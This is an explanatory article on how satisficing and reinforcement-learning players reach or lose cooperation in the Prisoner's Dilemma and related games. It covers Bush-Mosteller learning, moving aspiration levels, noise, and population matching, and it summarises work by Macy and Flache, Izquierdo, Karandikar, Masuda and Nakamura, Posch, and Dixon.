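In Chicken, mutual defection gives the worst payoff, so it pushes the players towards cooperation twice as hard as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They therefore start their attempts from a higher p and need less luck. Stag Hunt has the same balancing point as Chicken, but mutual cooperation gives the best payoff. At a learning rate of 0.5, each round of mutual cooperation moves p half of the remaining distance to 1, instead of a quarter, so the players need a much shorter run of such rounds.

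In the Prisoner's Dilemma run that Flache and Macy illustrate, the two players still lapsed often from mutual cooperation between rounds 20 and 60, but they recovered.

Macy and Flache described runs that stabilise in this way as "locked" into mutual cooperation, which is a slight exaggeration. A player who starts with some chance of defecting always keeps some chance, because each success closes only part of the gap between p, the probability of cooperating, and 1. Izquierdo and colleagues began their work after noticing that this seemed to contradict the reported lock-in rates, which were as high as 100% in some experiments. They point out that a simulation in which p reaches exactly 1 has departed from the model, perhaps through a rounding error. The contradiction disappears if locking in means that p is so close to 1 that another defection is very unlikely.

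### Certain cooperation that may never come

In *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2007) analyzed Bush-Mosteller players with fixed aspiration levels in two-player, two-action games. They proved that in all three social dilemmas, both players' probability of cooperating converges to 1, with probability 1, if their aspiration levels are above the maximin and mutual cooperation satisfies both. This holds for any starting probabilities and any learning rate.

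The proof, which Izquierdo's thesis sets out in full, uses two properties of the rule. First, if the same outcome keeps occurring, the players become increasingly likely to choose the actions that produce it. Second, whatever their current probabilities, the players have some chance of reaching mutual cooperation within three rounds. From there, they have some chance of never defecting again. A pair that fails can always try again, so the probability of failing forever is zero.

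This result doesn't cover how long the players have to wait. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated the running game 1,000 times for each of several learning rates, with A = 2 and both players starting at p = 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.5, nearly all the players were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. At 1/16, their probabilities of cooperating were still clustered around 0.37 after 2,097,152 rounds.

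The size of the steps explains most of this difference. A match at a learning rate of 1/16 closes only 1/32 of the remaining distance to 1. Climbing from 0.37 to 0.89 takes six consecutive matches at a learning rate of 0.5, but 55 at 1/16. The players can get there despite an occasional mismatch, but matches must outnumber mismatches by far more than usual over a long period. Slow learning averages out the short runs of luck that would otherwise lead the players out of mutual defection.

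More precisely, Izquierdo's thesis states that players follow the path of expected changes more closely as the learning rate falls, provided the number of rounds multiplied by the learning rate stays within a fixed limit. In the running game, this path leads to a cooperation probability of 0.37 from every starting point except certain cooperation. The expected changes therefore predict slow learners' behavior very well for a long time, but in the end the players do the opposite of what was predicted. Izquierdo and colleagues use "ultralong run", a term from earlier work in economics, for the period in which the final outcome becomes a good guide to behavior.

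Which of the two predictions matters depends on what the model is meant to explain. Izquierdo argues that we probably don't observe the final state of real social systems, because they adapt and reorganise so readily. On that view, the proof that cooperation is certain is of little use for predicting the behaviour of slow learners, which over any realistic period is an unstable mixture of cooperation, exploitation and mutual defection. For fast learners, the simulations match the proof.

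### Learning that slows down with success

The Bush-Mosteller learning rate is constant, so the thousandth success has the same proportional effect as the first. Under a rule by the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, a payoff has less effect as past payoffs accumulate. The player keeps a running total of the payoffs from each action and chooses each action with probability proportional to its total. Suppose cooperation has earned 30 points and defection 10, so the player cooperates with probability 0.75. Another 3 points from cooperating raise this to 0.767. If the totals were 300 and 100, the same 3 points would raise it only to 0.752.

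In *Stochastic Collusion and the Power Law of Learning*, Flache and Macy (2002) treat both rules as special cases of one general learning model and find that both predict stochastic collusion. They also show that Roth and Erev's rule implicitly assumes a "power law of learning", by which learning slows after success and speeds up after failure. When the rule includes an aspiration level, a payoff above that level counts as a success and adds to the player's total, while a payoff below it reduces the total and makes later payoffs count for more.

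This tendency should help players with an aspiration level of 2 in the running game. Near p = 0.37 they average 1.73 points a round, so their failures outweigh their successes and they keep learning quickly. Once they cooperate regularly, every round is a success, so their learning slows and a single defection does less damage than it would at a constant learning rate.

A lower aspiration level could reverse the first effect. With a level of 1.2 and p = 0.23, the players average 1.46 points a round, which is more than they aspire to. Their learning could then slow before they have had the lucky run they need. When learning slows with success, players keep doing whatever they were doing when they began to succeed, whether or not that is cooperation.

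### What small mistakes do

Izquierdo and colleagues also simulated players who have a small probability in each round of accidentally taking the action they did not choose. These mistakes rule out an endless run of mutual cooperation, because someone will eventually defect by accident.

One accidental defection can disrupt cooperation. Suppose both players are almost certain to cooperate, with A = 2 and a learning rate of 0.5, and one of them defects by mistake. The defector gets 4, the best possible reward for defecting, and the other player gets 0. Both players' p falls to 0.5. Neither player can tell that the defection was a mistake, and the one who made it has learned that defecting brings a high reward.

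With one mistake per player in every 1,000 rounds, this happens about once in 500 rounds. In the simulations with a learning rate of 0.5, the players soon returned to cooperation each time. At a learning rate of 0.25, a mistake lowers p only to 0.75 at first, but p usually stayed around 0.37 for a long time before the players recovered. Slower learning therefore makes cooperation harder to reach and to restore. More frequent mistakes also reduced average cooperation, because they interrupted the long runs that the players needed.

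As long as the aspiration level is in the right range, the damage is temporary, because mutual cooperation is the only outcome the players can settle on. The rarer their mistakes, the larger the share of time they eventually spend close to full cooperation.

Cooperation fares worse when the aspiration level is 0.5, because mutual defection is then satisfactory too. Izquierdo and colleagues started both players at p = 0.9 with a learning rate of 0.5. Without mistakes, about 70% of pairs settled on mutual cooperation and 30% on mutual defection. With even a small rate of mistakes, average cooperation declined over time, and the simulations suggest that only mutual defection persists as mistakes become very rare.

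As with the case-based learners, a lone deviation upsets mutual cooperation but not mutual defection. During mutual cooperation, a player's p still falls from nearly 1 to about 0.5 if it defects by accident. During mutual defection, a player who cooperates by accident gets 0, which is below its aspiration level, so it becomes even less likely to cooperate, while the other player becomes even more likely to defect.

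Such players cooperate with each other only when both make a mistake in the same round. Both then get 3, and p jumps from nearly 0 to about 0.36. With a mistake rate of 1 in 1,000, this happens about once in a million rounds, while a single mistake, which can upset cooperation, happens about once in 500. Even a pair that starts out cooperating is therefore likely to end up defecting, and to keep defecting for a very long time, because a payoff of 1 is good enough for both.

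## Do aspirations that move with experience secure cooperation or undo it?

Aspirations that move with experience can either secure cooperation or undo it, and the two best-known results point in opposite directions. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) proved in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* that two satisficing players whose aspiration levels slowly follow their payoffs will cooperate most of the time in the long run. Macy and Flache (2002) concluded from simulations that this movement, which they call habituation, destabilises cooperation and stabilises defection. Both used the same rule for moving the aspiration level, but their players respond differently to payoffs.

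### The updating rule

After each round, the player moves its aspiration level part of the way towards the payoff it has just received:

new A = (1 − h) × old A + h × latest payoff

The habituation rate, h, is a number between 0 and 1. At h = 0 the level never moves, and at h = 1 it always equals the last payoff. In between, the level is an average of all past payoffs, with more weight on recent ones. The table shows what happens to a level of 2 in the running game when both players keep defecting and get 1 each time.

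| Habituation rate | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 1.59 | 1.12 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.95 | 1.82 |

At a rate of 0.5, the players have accepted mutual defection almost completely after five rounds. At 0.01, they need 69 rounds to get halfway there.

With a fixed aspiration level, cooperation lasts in the running game only if that level is between 1 and 3. A moving level does not tend to stay inside this range. It falls to 1 under mutual defection and rises to 3 under mutual cooperation. When one player exploits the other, the exploited cooperator's level falls towards 0 and the exploiter's rises towards 4. Any outcome that lasts long enough therefore becomes acceptable to both players, even if the same player is exploited in every round. Whether cooperation wins in the long run depends on which of these outcomes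 best survives a disturbance.

### A theorem for slow aspirations

In the model of Karandikar and colleagues, a player repeats its last action if the payoff reached its aspiration level. Otherwise it switches with a probability that depends on how far the payoff fell short. Each player updates its level after every round, and occasional trembles shift the level at random. They prove that both players cooperate most of the time in the long run if updating is slow enough and trembles are rare enough. The result covers the Prisoner's Dilemma and, according to their summary, games of coordination and common interest.

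Napel (2002), in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, applied the same rule to a small bargaining game and spelled out the assumptions about switching. The probability of switching is zero when there is no shortfall and rises gradually but noticeably as the shortfall grows from zero. It never reaches 1, so even a badly disappointed player may repeat its action, a property called inertia.

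Without trembles, inertia allows any pair of actions to become permanent. An exploited player may happen to repeat its action for several rounds. Each round lowers its aspiration level, so it is less disappointed and less likely to switch. Napel shows that play always settles on some pair eventually, and that the starting point can determine which one. Trembles then determine which of the possible pairs lasts, because they repeatedly disturb whichever one the players have reached.

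The running game illustrates the argument when it uses the switching probabilities from Napel's simulations, in which a player switches with a probability equal to its shortfall, up to a maximum of 0.3. Let h be 0.01, and suppose that players X and Y have defected for so long that both their aspiration levels have fallen to 1. A small upward tremble can dislodge the players from defection as follows.

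1. X's level jumps to 1.1. A payoff of 1 now falls slightly short, so X has a 10% chance of switching in the next round. Its level sinks back so slowly that X is almost certain to try cooperation before it is content again.
2. X cooperates alone and gets 0, while Y gets 4. X soon goes back to defecting, but Y has had a taste of something better. Three such rounds lower X's level by about 0.03 and raise Y's by about 0.09.
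3. Both players now find mutual defection slightly disappointing, so either may try cooperation. Each one-sided round pays the two of them 4 points in total, compared with 2 from mutual defection. With these switching probabilities, further attempts therefore tend to raise their aspirations.
4. Eventually both are likely to switch in the same round. They get 3 each, which satisfies them, and they continue to cooperate while their levels climb to 3.

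If an attempt fails before the fourth step, the players keep defecting until another tremble occurs. A failed attempt here makes the better-paid partner harder to satisfy, whereas among the averaging agents it made that partner less inclined to experiment.

A tremble can similarly disrupt mutual cooperation by lifting X's aspiration level from 3 to 3.1. X will probably defect at some point, get 4 and be satisfied. Y then gets 0, which is 3 points short of its aspiration, and has a 30% chance per round of switching to defection. Once Y switches, both get 1 while still aspiring to about 3, so each has a 30% chance of switching in every round of mutual defection. If only one switches, it gets 0 and later goes back to defecting, but if both switch in the same round, they return to mutual cooperation.

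From mutual defection, this takes about 27 rounds on average, provided that both levels stay between 1.3 and 3, which is likely at this slow rate. The players average about 1.6 points a round during the search because some rounds are one-sided, so their levels drift towards 1.6 rather than 1. After 27 rounds, the levels would typically still be around 2.6 to 2.8, so mutual defection would remain unsatisfactory and a payoff of 3 would again satisfy both players.

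A tremble is more likely to end mutual defection than mutual cooperation. A single tremble gives players who always defect a good chance of reaching cooperation. For players who cooperate, a tremble leads to permanent defection only if they keep failing to cooperate at the same time until both aspiration levels have fallen to about 1, which becomes less likely the more slowly aspirations update. Permanent exploitation is unlikely for the same reason, because the victim's aspiration level would have to fall to 0 before the victim switched. Downward trembles do no harm in either case, since a player who expects less is still content.

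The speed of updating affects both halves of the argument. Using the same switching probabilities, the table shows the chance that a tremble of 0.1 makes a defecting player try cooperation at least once, and the chance that a cooperator never responds when its partner starts to exploit it.

| Habituation rate | Tries cooperation after a tremble | Gets used to being exploited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 70% |
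| 0.5 | 19% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 64% | below 0.01% |
| 0.01 | above 99.9% | practically zero |

At a rate of 1, the victim only has to repeat its action once for its aspiration level to reach 0, and a payoff of 0 then satisfies it. The exploiter is also satisfied with its payoff of 4, so the exploitation lasts until the next tremble.

Trembles must be rare so that the players have time to settle between them. If recovery takes about 30 rounds and a tremble occurs every 50, they spend much of their time recovering. In the proof for the bargaining game, Napel first lets trembles become vanishingly rare and only then lets updating become very slow. The result therefore describes a limit and does not predict how much a given pair would cooperate after, say, 1,000 rounds.

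Napel's simulations suggest that players need not be very close to the limit, at least in the bargaining game. There, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and the other can reject the unequal one, leaving both with nothing. With a habituation rate of 0.2 and each player trembling about once in 20 rounds, the players ended up with nothing in only 1.5% of rounds. But disagreement is easier to end in this game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because either player can end it alone, by making a better offer or by accepting the bad one, whereas two defectors have to switch in the same round.

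The bargaining game also shows that the rule does not always favour an equal outcome. Both the equal and the unequal split can last, and the sizes of the trembles determine which one the players mostly settle on. Exploitation is more fragile in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the exploited player can always get at least 1 by defecting, whereas the responder in the bargaining game gets 1 from accepting the unequal split and 0 from refusing it.

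### Aspirations that must match average payoffs

Four years before the theorem, Bendor and colleagues tried a different way of tying aspirations to experience. Their players keep a fixed aspiration level throughout the game, but the level counts as an equilibrium only if it equals the average payoff it leads to. A player who aspires to 2 and earns 3 in the long run would presumably start to expect more, so a level of 2 doesn't meet this condition. Bendor and colleagues call aspirations that do meet it consistent.

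The test also requires stability against small trembles. Otherwise, almost anything could pass. For example, two players who are certain to defect and expect a payoff of exactly 1 would never have a reason to change. In this model, a tremble gives a player a new, randomly chosen probability for each action but leaves the aspiration level unchanged, as if the player had forgotten the past or a newcomer had taken over.

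The running game belongs to the class of Prisoner's Dilemmas that Bendor and colleagues analyse. If both players have the same aspiration level, strictly between 1 and 3, they eventually settle on mutual cooperation and get 3, which is more than they aspired to. So no such level can be consistent, and the only remaining candidates at which both players earn the same are 1 and 3.

An aspiration level of 3 passes the test. Suppose both players expect slightly less than 3 and one of them tries defecting. The defector gets 4, its partner gets 0, and both become more inclined to defect. Soon both are defecting and getting 1, which disappoints them and pushes them back towards cooperation. Bendor and colleagues point out that an observer would think these were sophisticated players punishing defection, although neither is trying to punish the other.

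An aspiration level of 1 also meets the requirement, at least in a slightly weaker form that allows a small gap between the level and the average payoff while trembles still occur. The proof rests on how many trembles it takes to move the players from one stable outcome to the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable at this level. One tremble is enough to end cooperation, because the player left cooperating alone gets 0 and switches, but defection ends only if both players tremble at once. As trembles become rare, the pair therefore spends nearly all its time defecting, and its average payoff approaches the aspiration level of 1.

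This seems to conflict with the theorem of Karandikar and colleagues, in which mutual defection does not survive. The results differ because of how Y's aspiration level responds when X cooperates alone. In the 1994 model, Y gets 4 but its level stays at 1, so Y is fully content with mutual defection again as soon as X gives up. In the 1998 model, the same payoff raises Y's level, so X's attempt also makes Y more likely to try cooperation. One tremble can then be enough to get both players out of mutual defection.

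In their 1994 model, Bendor and colleagues could not rule out a lasting unequal outcome in which one player defects more often than the other and earns an average payoff above 3, while the other gets between 1 and 3. They described their consistent aspirations as resting points of a fuller theory, still to be developed, in which aspirations would change during play. They returned to the question in *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1998), where players inherit their aspirations from society or develop them slowly as they gain experience.

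### How satisfaction wears off

Macy and Flache added the same rule for updating aspirations to their Bush-Mosteller players, who cooperate with probability p and raise or lower p after each payoff. They wanted to see whether experience would guide aspirations into the range that supports cooperation. It did not, and updating aspirations worked worse than fixing them at a well-chosen level.

Two players in the running game each start with p = 0.5, an aspiration level of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5, and happen to cooperate round after round. With a fixed level, p would approach 1. A moving level rises toward the 3 points each player earns per round, so the same payoff reinforces cooperation less and less. Once the level reaches 3, another round of mutual cooperation no longer changes p. The table shows where p ends up after an unbroken run of mutual cooperation.

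| Habituation rate | Final p | Chance that at least one player defects in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 11% |
| 0.01 | almost 1 | practically zero |

The outcome therefore depends on whether the players learn to cooperate faster than they habituate. If they habituate too soon, they stop learning before cooperation has become a firm habit. One of them soon defects, and they find it hard to recover. At an aspiration level of 3, the victim's p falls by half, from 0.94 to 0.47, and the exploiter's falls to 0.79. With a fixed level of 2, further mutual cooperation would repair the damage. But now it gives the players little or no satisfaction, so it hardly raises p.

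Habituation sustains defection in the same way. Once the aspiration level has fallen to 1, mutual defection no longer makes the players more likely to cooperate. As with a fixed level that is too low, a lone attempt at cooperation then makes both of them more likely to defect. Only mutual cooperation can still raise p, and it is very rare when both players have a low p.

The last row of the table suggests that very slow habituation should do little harm to established cooperation. But it does not help the players reach it, because with a nearly fixed aspiration level they still need a lucky run of matching moves.

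### Reacting strongly enough

The comparison that bears most directly on the disagreement comes from Masuda and Nakamura (2011), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*. They kept the structure of Macy and Flache's model, including the updating rule, and changed only the formula for the stimulus:

s = tanh[β × (payoff − A)]

The function tanh keeps the stimulus s between −1 and 1, and the parameter β determines how strongly the player reacts to a difference between its payoff and its aspiration level. If β is small, s stays close to zero and the player changes its behaviour only a little. If β is large, even a moderate difference brings s close to −1 or 1. The learning rate from the Bush-Mosteller formula is omitted, so a stimulus of 1 makes the player certain to repeat its action and a stimulus of −1 makes it certain to switch.

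Masuda and Nakamura used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and started both players at p = 0.5 with an aspiration level of 2.25, the average of the four payoffs. They varied β and h, and averaged the share of cooperation over 100 trials for each setting. Players cooperated in a large share of rounds when h was small and β was above about 2.7. This result appeared within 100 rounds, and it weakened only somewhat when players took the wrong action by mistake in 10% of rounds.

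For comparison, Masuda and Nakamura also ran Macy and Flache's original formula for 1,000 rounds without mistakes, over a range of learning rates and habituation rates. It produced some cooperation, but much less than the new formula. They attribute the difference to the original formula's weaker stimulus. At the starting level of 2.25, mutual cooperation gives a stimulus of at most 0.27 under the original formula and 0.98 under the new one with β = 3.

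The higher temptation payoff of 5 makes this contrast starker than in the running game, because the original formula divides by the largest possible distance between a payoff and the aspiration level. With a temptation of 4 and a level of 2, the stimulus would be 0.5. But cooperation also became rare when Masuda and Nakamura lowered β in their own model and left everything else unchanged, which is good evidence that the strength of the reaction matters in itself.

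The outcome depends on whether players learn to cooperate before they habituate to the payoff. For two players in the running game with p = 0.5, A = 2, β = 3 and a fairly fast habituation rate of 0.3, one round of mutual cooperation raises p to 0.998. After a second, each player's chance of defecting is below 1 in 10,000. Their satisfaction wears off soon afterwards, but by then they are almost certain to cooperate. A player using the original formula with a learning rate of 0.5 would have reached only p = 0.625 after the first round.

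Such players behave much like win-stay, lose-shift (Pavlov) players, but with aspiration levels that change. If β is infinite and h is zero, they are exactly win-stay, lose-shift players. Masuda and Nakamura found that players can be somewhat less decisive than Pavlov, and let their aspirations change, without losing cooperation.

A strong reaction helps most when both players have it. In further runs, a player with h = 0.3 and β = 3 mostly cooperated with partners with similar values, but cooperated less with partners with a low β. Both players have to switch at the same time to leave mutual defection, and a hesitant partner makes that less likely.

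### Moving slowly enough

Even decisive players fail to secure cooperation if their aspirations move too fast. The next table shows two players in the running game who switch only when disappointed, and always do so then. Both have cooperated long enough for their aspirations to reach 3 when X defects by mistake. Each entry lists X's move first.

| Round | h = 0.3 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (X's mistake) | Defect, cooperate | Defect, cooperate |
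| 2 | Both defect | Both defect |
| 3 | Both cooperate | Cooperate, defect |
| 4 | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| 5 | Both cooperate | Defect, cooperate |

At a rate of 0.3, the mistake lowers Y's level from 3 to 2.1 and raises X's to 3.3. A payoff of 1 in round 2 disappoints both, so both switch back to cooperating. At a rate of 1, being exploited lowers Y's level straight to 0. Y is then pleased to get 1 in round 2 and keeps defecting, while X, who now expects 4, is disappointed and switches to cooperation. The players then take turns being exploited, with mutual defection in between. They average 1.5 points a round and do not both cooperate again unless another mistake happens to restore cooperation.

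For these players, the dividing line is h = 2/3. Being exploited once lowers the victim's aspiration level from 3 to 3 × (1 − h). If h is below 2/3, that level is still above 1, the payoff from mutual defection, so mutual defection in the next round disappoints the victim as well.

The example agrees with an earlier mathematical study, *The efficiency of adapting aspiration levels* (Posch, Pichler and Sigmund, 1999). According to Masuda and Nakamura's summary of its Prisoner's Dilemma results, players who always switch when disappointed have difficulty cooperating if their aspiration level is their previous payoff. But they establish mutual cooperation if the level moves extremely slowly and the temptation payoff is not too large.

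The condition on temptation probably concerns the payoffs during and just after a mistake. A player who defects by mistake gets T and then P, and one whose partner does so gets S and then P. If T were so large that these four payoffs averaged more than R, mistakes would slowly raise aspirations above R and make mutual cooperation disappointing. In the running game, T would have to exceed 10, and taking turns defecting would then already yield more than mutual cooperation.

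Posch and colleagues studied two-player, two-action games in general and concluded that in a large variety of social interactions, rules based only on a player's own payoff cannot be enough to reach an efficient outcome. So even if slow aspirations work well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they are not a general solution.

Masuda and Nakamura extended the favourable result to cases between the two extremes. With β = 3 and mistakes in 2% of rounds, they varied the ratio of the partner's gain from a cooperator's gift to the cooperator's own loss. The minimum ratio needed for cooperation was nearly the same for all habituation rates up to about 0.25. Above that, faster habituation made cooperation harder to achieve. The conclusion about speed is therefore the same for decisive players and players with inertia.

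Aspirations can also move too slowly for the time available. In runs of 1,000 rounds, Masuda and Nakamura found that the starting level strongly affected cooperation when h was below about 0.03. Players who started with a level between P and R cooperated, because their level stayed in that range and they behaved like Pavlov players. Those who started outside it cooperated little, because their level did not reach it in time. The starting level does not affect the result in the theorem of Karandikar and colleagues, but only because the theorem allows players as many rounds as they need.

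### Inertia and trembles

Other differences between the models are harder to assess. Izquierdo and colleagues observe that theorems of the 1998 kind assume inertia, a bias towards repeating the action just taken. Macy and Flache's players lack this bias. If a player who cooperates with probability 0.95 happens to defect and receives a payoff of 4, it is satisfied but will cooperate in the next round almost half the time. A satisfied player in the 1998 model would certainly defect again. The theorems therefore do not apply to Macy and Flache's model, so the simulations do not contradict the theorems.

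That settles the logical question but leaves open whether inertia makes the difference in practice. Masuda and Nakamura's results suggest that a disappointed player's reluctance to switch, at least, is not essential. With a high β, their players almost always switch after a clear disappointment, and they still cooperate. As in the 1998 model, however, a clearly satisfied player almost always repeats its action. This may be the part of the bias that matters, but none of these studies varies it separately from the strength of the reaction.

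In the proof, inertia guarantees that players whose aspirations are unattainable or mismatched can repeat their actions long enough for their aspirations to adjust. Without it, two players with aspirations above 3 would switch together between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In the running game, their average payoff of 2 would eventually lower their aspirations, so they would still return to cooperation. That may not happen in other games.

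Trembles in the aspiration level are also essential to the theorem, because without them a pair that had settled on mutual defection would defect forever. Masuda and Nakamura's players have no such trembles, but they cooperated when their aspirations started at a suitable level, even without mistakes in their actions. Players already used to defection do need some disturbance, but it does not have to affect their aspirations directly. If one player cooperates by mistake, the partner receives 4, which raises the partner's aspiration level above 1, as in the second step of the proof.

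The effect of trembles on Macy and Flache's players is less clear. An upward tremble would make mutual defection disappointing again and push them towards cooperation for a while. But if it struck players who were already cooperating, it would make mutual cooperation disappointing, and these players return to cooperation only through another lucky run. More time might help them, but the proof that players with fixed aspirations eventually cooperate for good does not carry over, because the habit of cooperating can stop growing stronger before it is secure when aspirations move.

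## What happens with many players or changing partners?

Cooperation learned from past payoffs usually weakens when partners keep changing, because a player who defects no longer bears the consequences. In a fixed pair of win-stay, lose-shift players with an aspiration level of 2, if X defects by mistake, its partner Y defects in the next round. That hurts X too, and both then return to cooperation.

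The outcome changes if the same players belong to a population of 1,000 that forms new random pairs every round. X gets 4, is content and defects again, but against someone else. Y also defects in the next round, which hurts a third player instead of X. At first, each defector usually turns a cooperating partner into another defector, so the number of defectors roughly doubles every round. If a share x of the players cooperates in one round, a share of x² + (1 − x)² cooperates in the next, because players cooperate after matching moves. The share stays the same only at 1 and at one half, and any mistake moves the population away from 1. A single mistake would typically leave about half the players defecting within a dozen rounds.

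### New partners every round

Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999), in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, modelled a large population whose members meet a new partner every round. All players share one aspiration level, which follows a statistic such as the population's average payoff. Dissatisfied players switch actions at a rate that rises with their disappointment. The population settles in the long run, and if the players are responsive enough, a constant share of them, always less than half, cooperates.

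The running game shows where the limit comes from. When a share x cooperates, the average payoff is 1 + 2x. Anyone who met a cooperator got 3 or 4 and is content. A cooperator who met a defector got 0, and a defector who met a defector got 1, so both are disappointed, but the cooperator more so. Once the aspiration level has caught up with the average, the two flows balance when

x × f(1 + 2x) = (1 − x) × f(2x)

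where f gives the switching rate for a particular shortfall. The rate on the left is higher, so x must be smaller than 1 − x. If the rate is proportional to the shortfall, exactly a quarter of the players cooperate. If it is proportional to the square of the shortfall, players hardly react to small disappointments and cooperation dies out.

Karandikar and colleagues proved a more favourable theorem for the two-player case. According to *Coexistence of Strategies and Culturally-specific Common Knowledge* by Antoci, Sacco and Zarri, Vega-Redondo and Palomino attribute this result to the feedback that arises when there are only a few players.

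### Whose payoff sets the standard

Full cooperation is still possible when partners change. Posch (2001), in *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation*, also rematched a large population every round, but had each player use one other individual's last payoff as its aspiration level. A player who earned less than that switches to the other action. Posch proved that everyone ends up cooperating if players compare themselves with the opponent they are about to face, but defecting if they compare themselves with an unrelated player.

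Comparing payoffs with a new opponent restores some of the feedback that rematching removes. If a defector who got 1 in the last round meets a cooperator who got 3, the defector switches to cooperation and both get 3. If the defector had instead compared payoffs with someone it wasn't about to play, it would still have switched, but its actual opponent might well have defected and left it with 0. Exploitation can also backfire. If a player who got 4 meets a new opponent who got 3, the opponent is dissatisfied and switches to defection, so both get 1.

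Both processes are slow. If half the players cooperate at first, Posch's equations imply that about 98% of them are in mutual cooperation after 100 rounds when they compare themselves with their opponents. When they compare themselves with unrelated players, about 5% still cooperate by then. The process is much faster when players copy a better-paid opponent's action instead of simply switching, with fewer than 1 in 1,000 defecting by the sixth round.

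Posch argues that people are more likely to compare themselves with those they deal with than with strangers, which seems plausible. But the rule requires each player to know what its new opponent earned in the last round, while the learners in the earlier two-player models needed to know only their own payoffs.

### Fixed partners and an economy-wide standard

Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, kept the pairs together but tied their aspiration level to profits across the economy. The model has many separate markets, each with the same two competing firms throughout. The firms satisfice, and in the long run they must aspire to at least the economy's average profit, because firms that earn less face pressure from the capital market, such as takeovers. Cooperation here means collusion, which benefits the two firms but usually harms their customers.

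Dixon proved that the share of colluding markets approaches 100% if it is ever above zero. A colluding pair earns at least the average, so it never changes, and the share never falls. Any market where a firm earns less than the average has some chance of reaching collusion, so the share of such markets shrinks towards zero. In the remaining markets, every firm earns at least the average, which is possible only if they all earn the same. Since some of these markets already collude, all of them must.

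In the running game, suppose that 10% of pairs cooperate and the rest defect. The average payoff is 1.2, so the defectors, who get 1, are dissatisfied. If dissatisfied players choose their next action at random, a quarter of the defecting pairs start cooperating in the next round. In another half, only one player cooperates, and that player gets 0 and keeps choosing at random. After about 40 rounds, 99% of pairs cooperate. In the two-player models, aspirations could sink to the payoff from mutual defection, but here they cannot as long as other pairs are doing better. Cooperation fails to start only if every pair defects, because everyone then earns the average.

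Dixon also shows how collusion can fail when the assumptions don't hold. If dissatisfied firms always choose the best reply to their competitor, they only switch to defection, so collusion cannot spread. If taking advantage of a cooperator pays too much, even colluding firms can earn less than the average. With payoffs of 6, 2, 1 and 0 and random switching, only 12.5% of markets collude at any one time, while in 50% both firms defect and in the rest one cooperates and the other defects. Unequal firms cause a similar problem, because the less efficient one earns below the average even when everyone colludes, so it keeps experimenting unless it aspires to less.

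Dixon simulated firms that choose among 21 levels of output. Average profit reached the collusive level but fell sharply several times on the way. Whenever the average rose above the profit in some type of market, all the firms in markets of that type began to experiment at once.

| Model | Partners | Aspiration level | Long-run cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vega-Redondo and Palomino | New every round | Population statistic, such as the average | Less than half |
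| Posch | New every round | Last payoff of an unrelated player | None |
| Posch | New every round | Last payoff of the current opponent | Full |
| Dixon | Fixed | At least the average across all pairs | Full from almost every start |

The difference between the first and last rows comes mainly from whether partners stay together, since a population average can set the standard in both. A cooperating pair in Dixon's economy is safe from defectors elsewhere, but Vega-Redondo and Palomino's cooperators risk being matched with a defector every round.

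### Noisy switching in large and small populations

The limit of one half also appears when the aspiration level is fixed and players switch with some randomness. Du, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, studied a population in which one randomly chosen player at a time compares its expected payoff with a shared level A. It switches with probability

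1 / (1 + e^(−ω(A − payoff)))

The number ω measures how much payoffs affect whether players switch. At zero, players switch half the time whatever they earn, and at very high values they switch only when dissatisfied.

Du and colleagues proved that in two-player games with small ω, cooperation is the more common action only if R + S is greater than T + P. In the running example, R + S is 3 and T + P is 5, so defection is more common. The aspiration level does not appear in this condition because raising it makes cooperators and defectors more likely to switch actions by nearly the same amount.

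In *Satisfied-defect, unsatisfied-cooperate*, Lim and Wittek (2018) derived a formula for very large populations. When ω is small, it gives a cooperating share of about 1/2 − ω/8 in the running game. The share also stayed below half in their numerical results for large ω. Defectors always earn one point more than cooperators who face the same mix of partners, so defectors are less likely to switch.

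To get cooperation above half, Lim and Wittek changed the rule so that dissatisfied players tend to cooperate and satisfied players tend to defect, whatever they did before. In the running game, players then cooperate more often than they defect if the aspiration level is above 2. But this is no longer satisficing, since a satisfied cooperator tends to abandon the action that satisfied it.

When payoffs strongly affect players' choices, the initial share of cooperators can affect the outcome. *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* (Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues, 2023) analyses a large population with payoffs equivalent to those of the running game. Without noise and with A = 2, cooperators are content if at least two thirds of the population cooperates, and defectors if at least one third does. A population that starts with 90% cooperators therefore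 stays at 90%, while one that starts with 10% or 50% ends up with about a third cooperating.

With a little noise, such frozen states eventually break down, and cooperation falls to a lower level that doesn't depend on the starting conditions. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues found that this decline can take longer than a typical laboratory experiment, so a high rate of cooperation in a short experiment or simulation may reflect starting conditions that favored cooperation. They also found that the eventual level of cooperation rises with the aspiration level when noise is low. Du and colleagues' finding that aspirations make no difference therefore holds only when payoffs matter little.

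Du and colleagues compared their rule with imitation, in which players tend to copy someone who earns more. In two-player games, both rules favour the same action when payoffs matter little, but in larger groups they can favour different ones. Suppose a group of ten gets a benefit only if enough members contribute, and a multiplier determines how much their contributions are worth. The table shows how large the multiplier must be for contributing to become the more common action.

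| Contributors needed | Aspiration rule | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | above 8.1 | above 7 |
| 7 of 10 | above 0.7 | above 3 |

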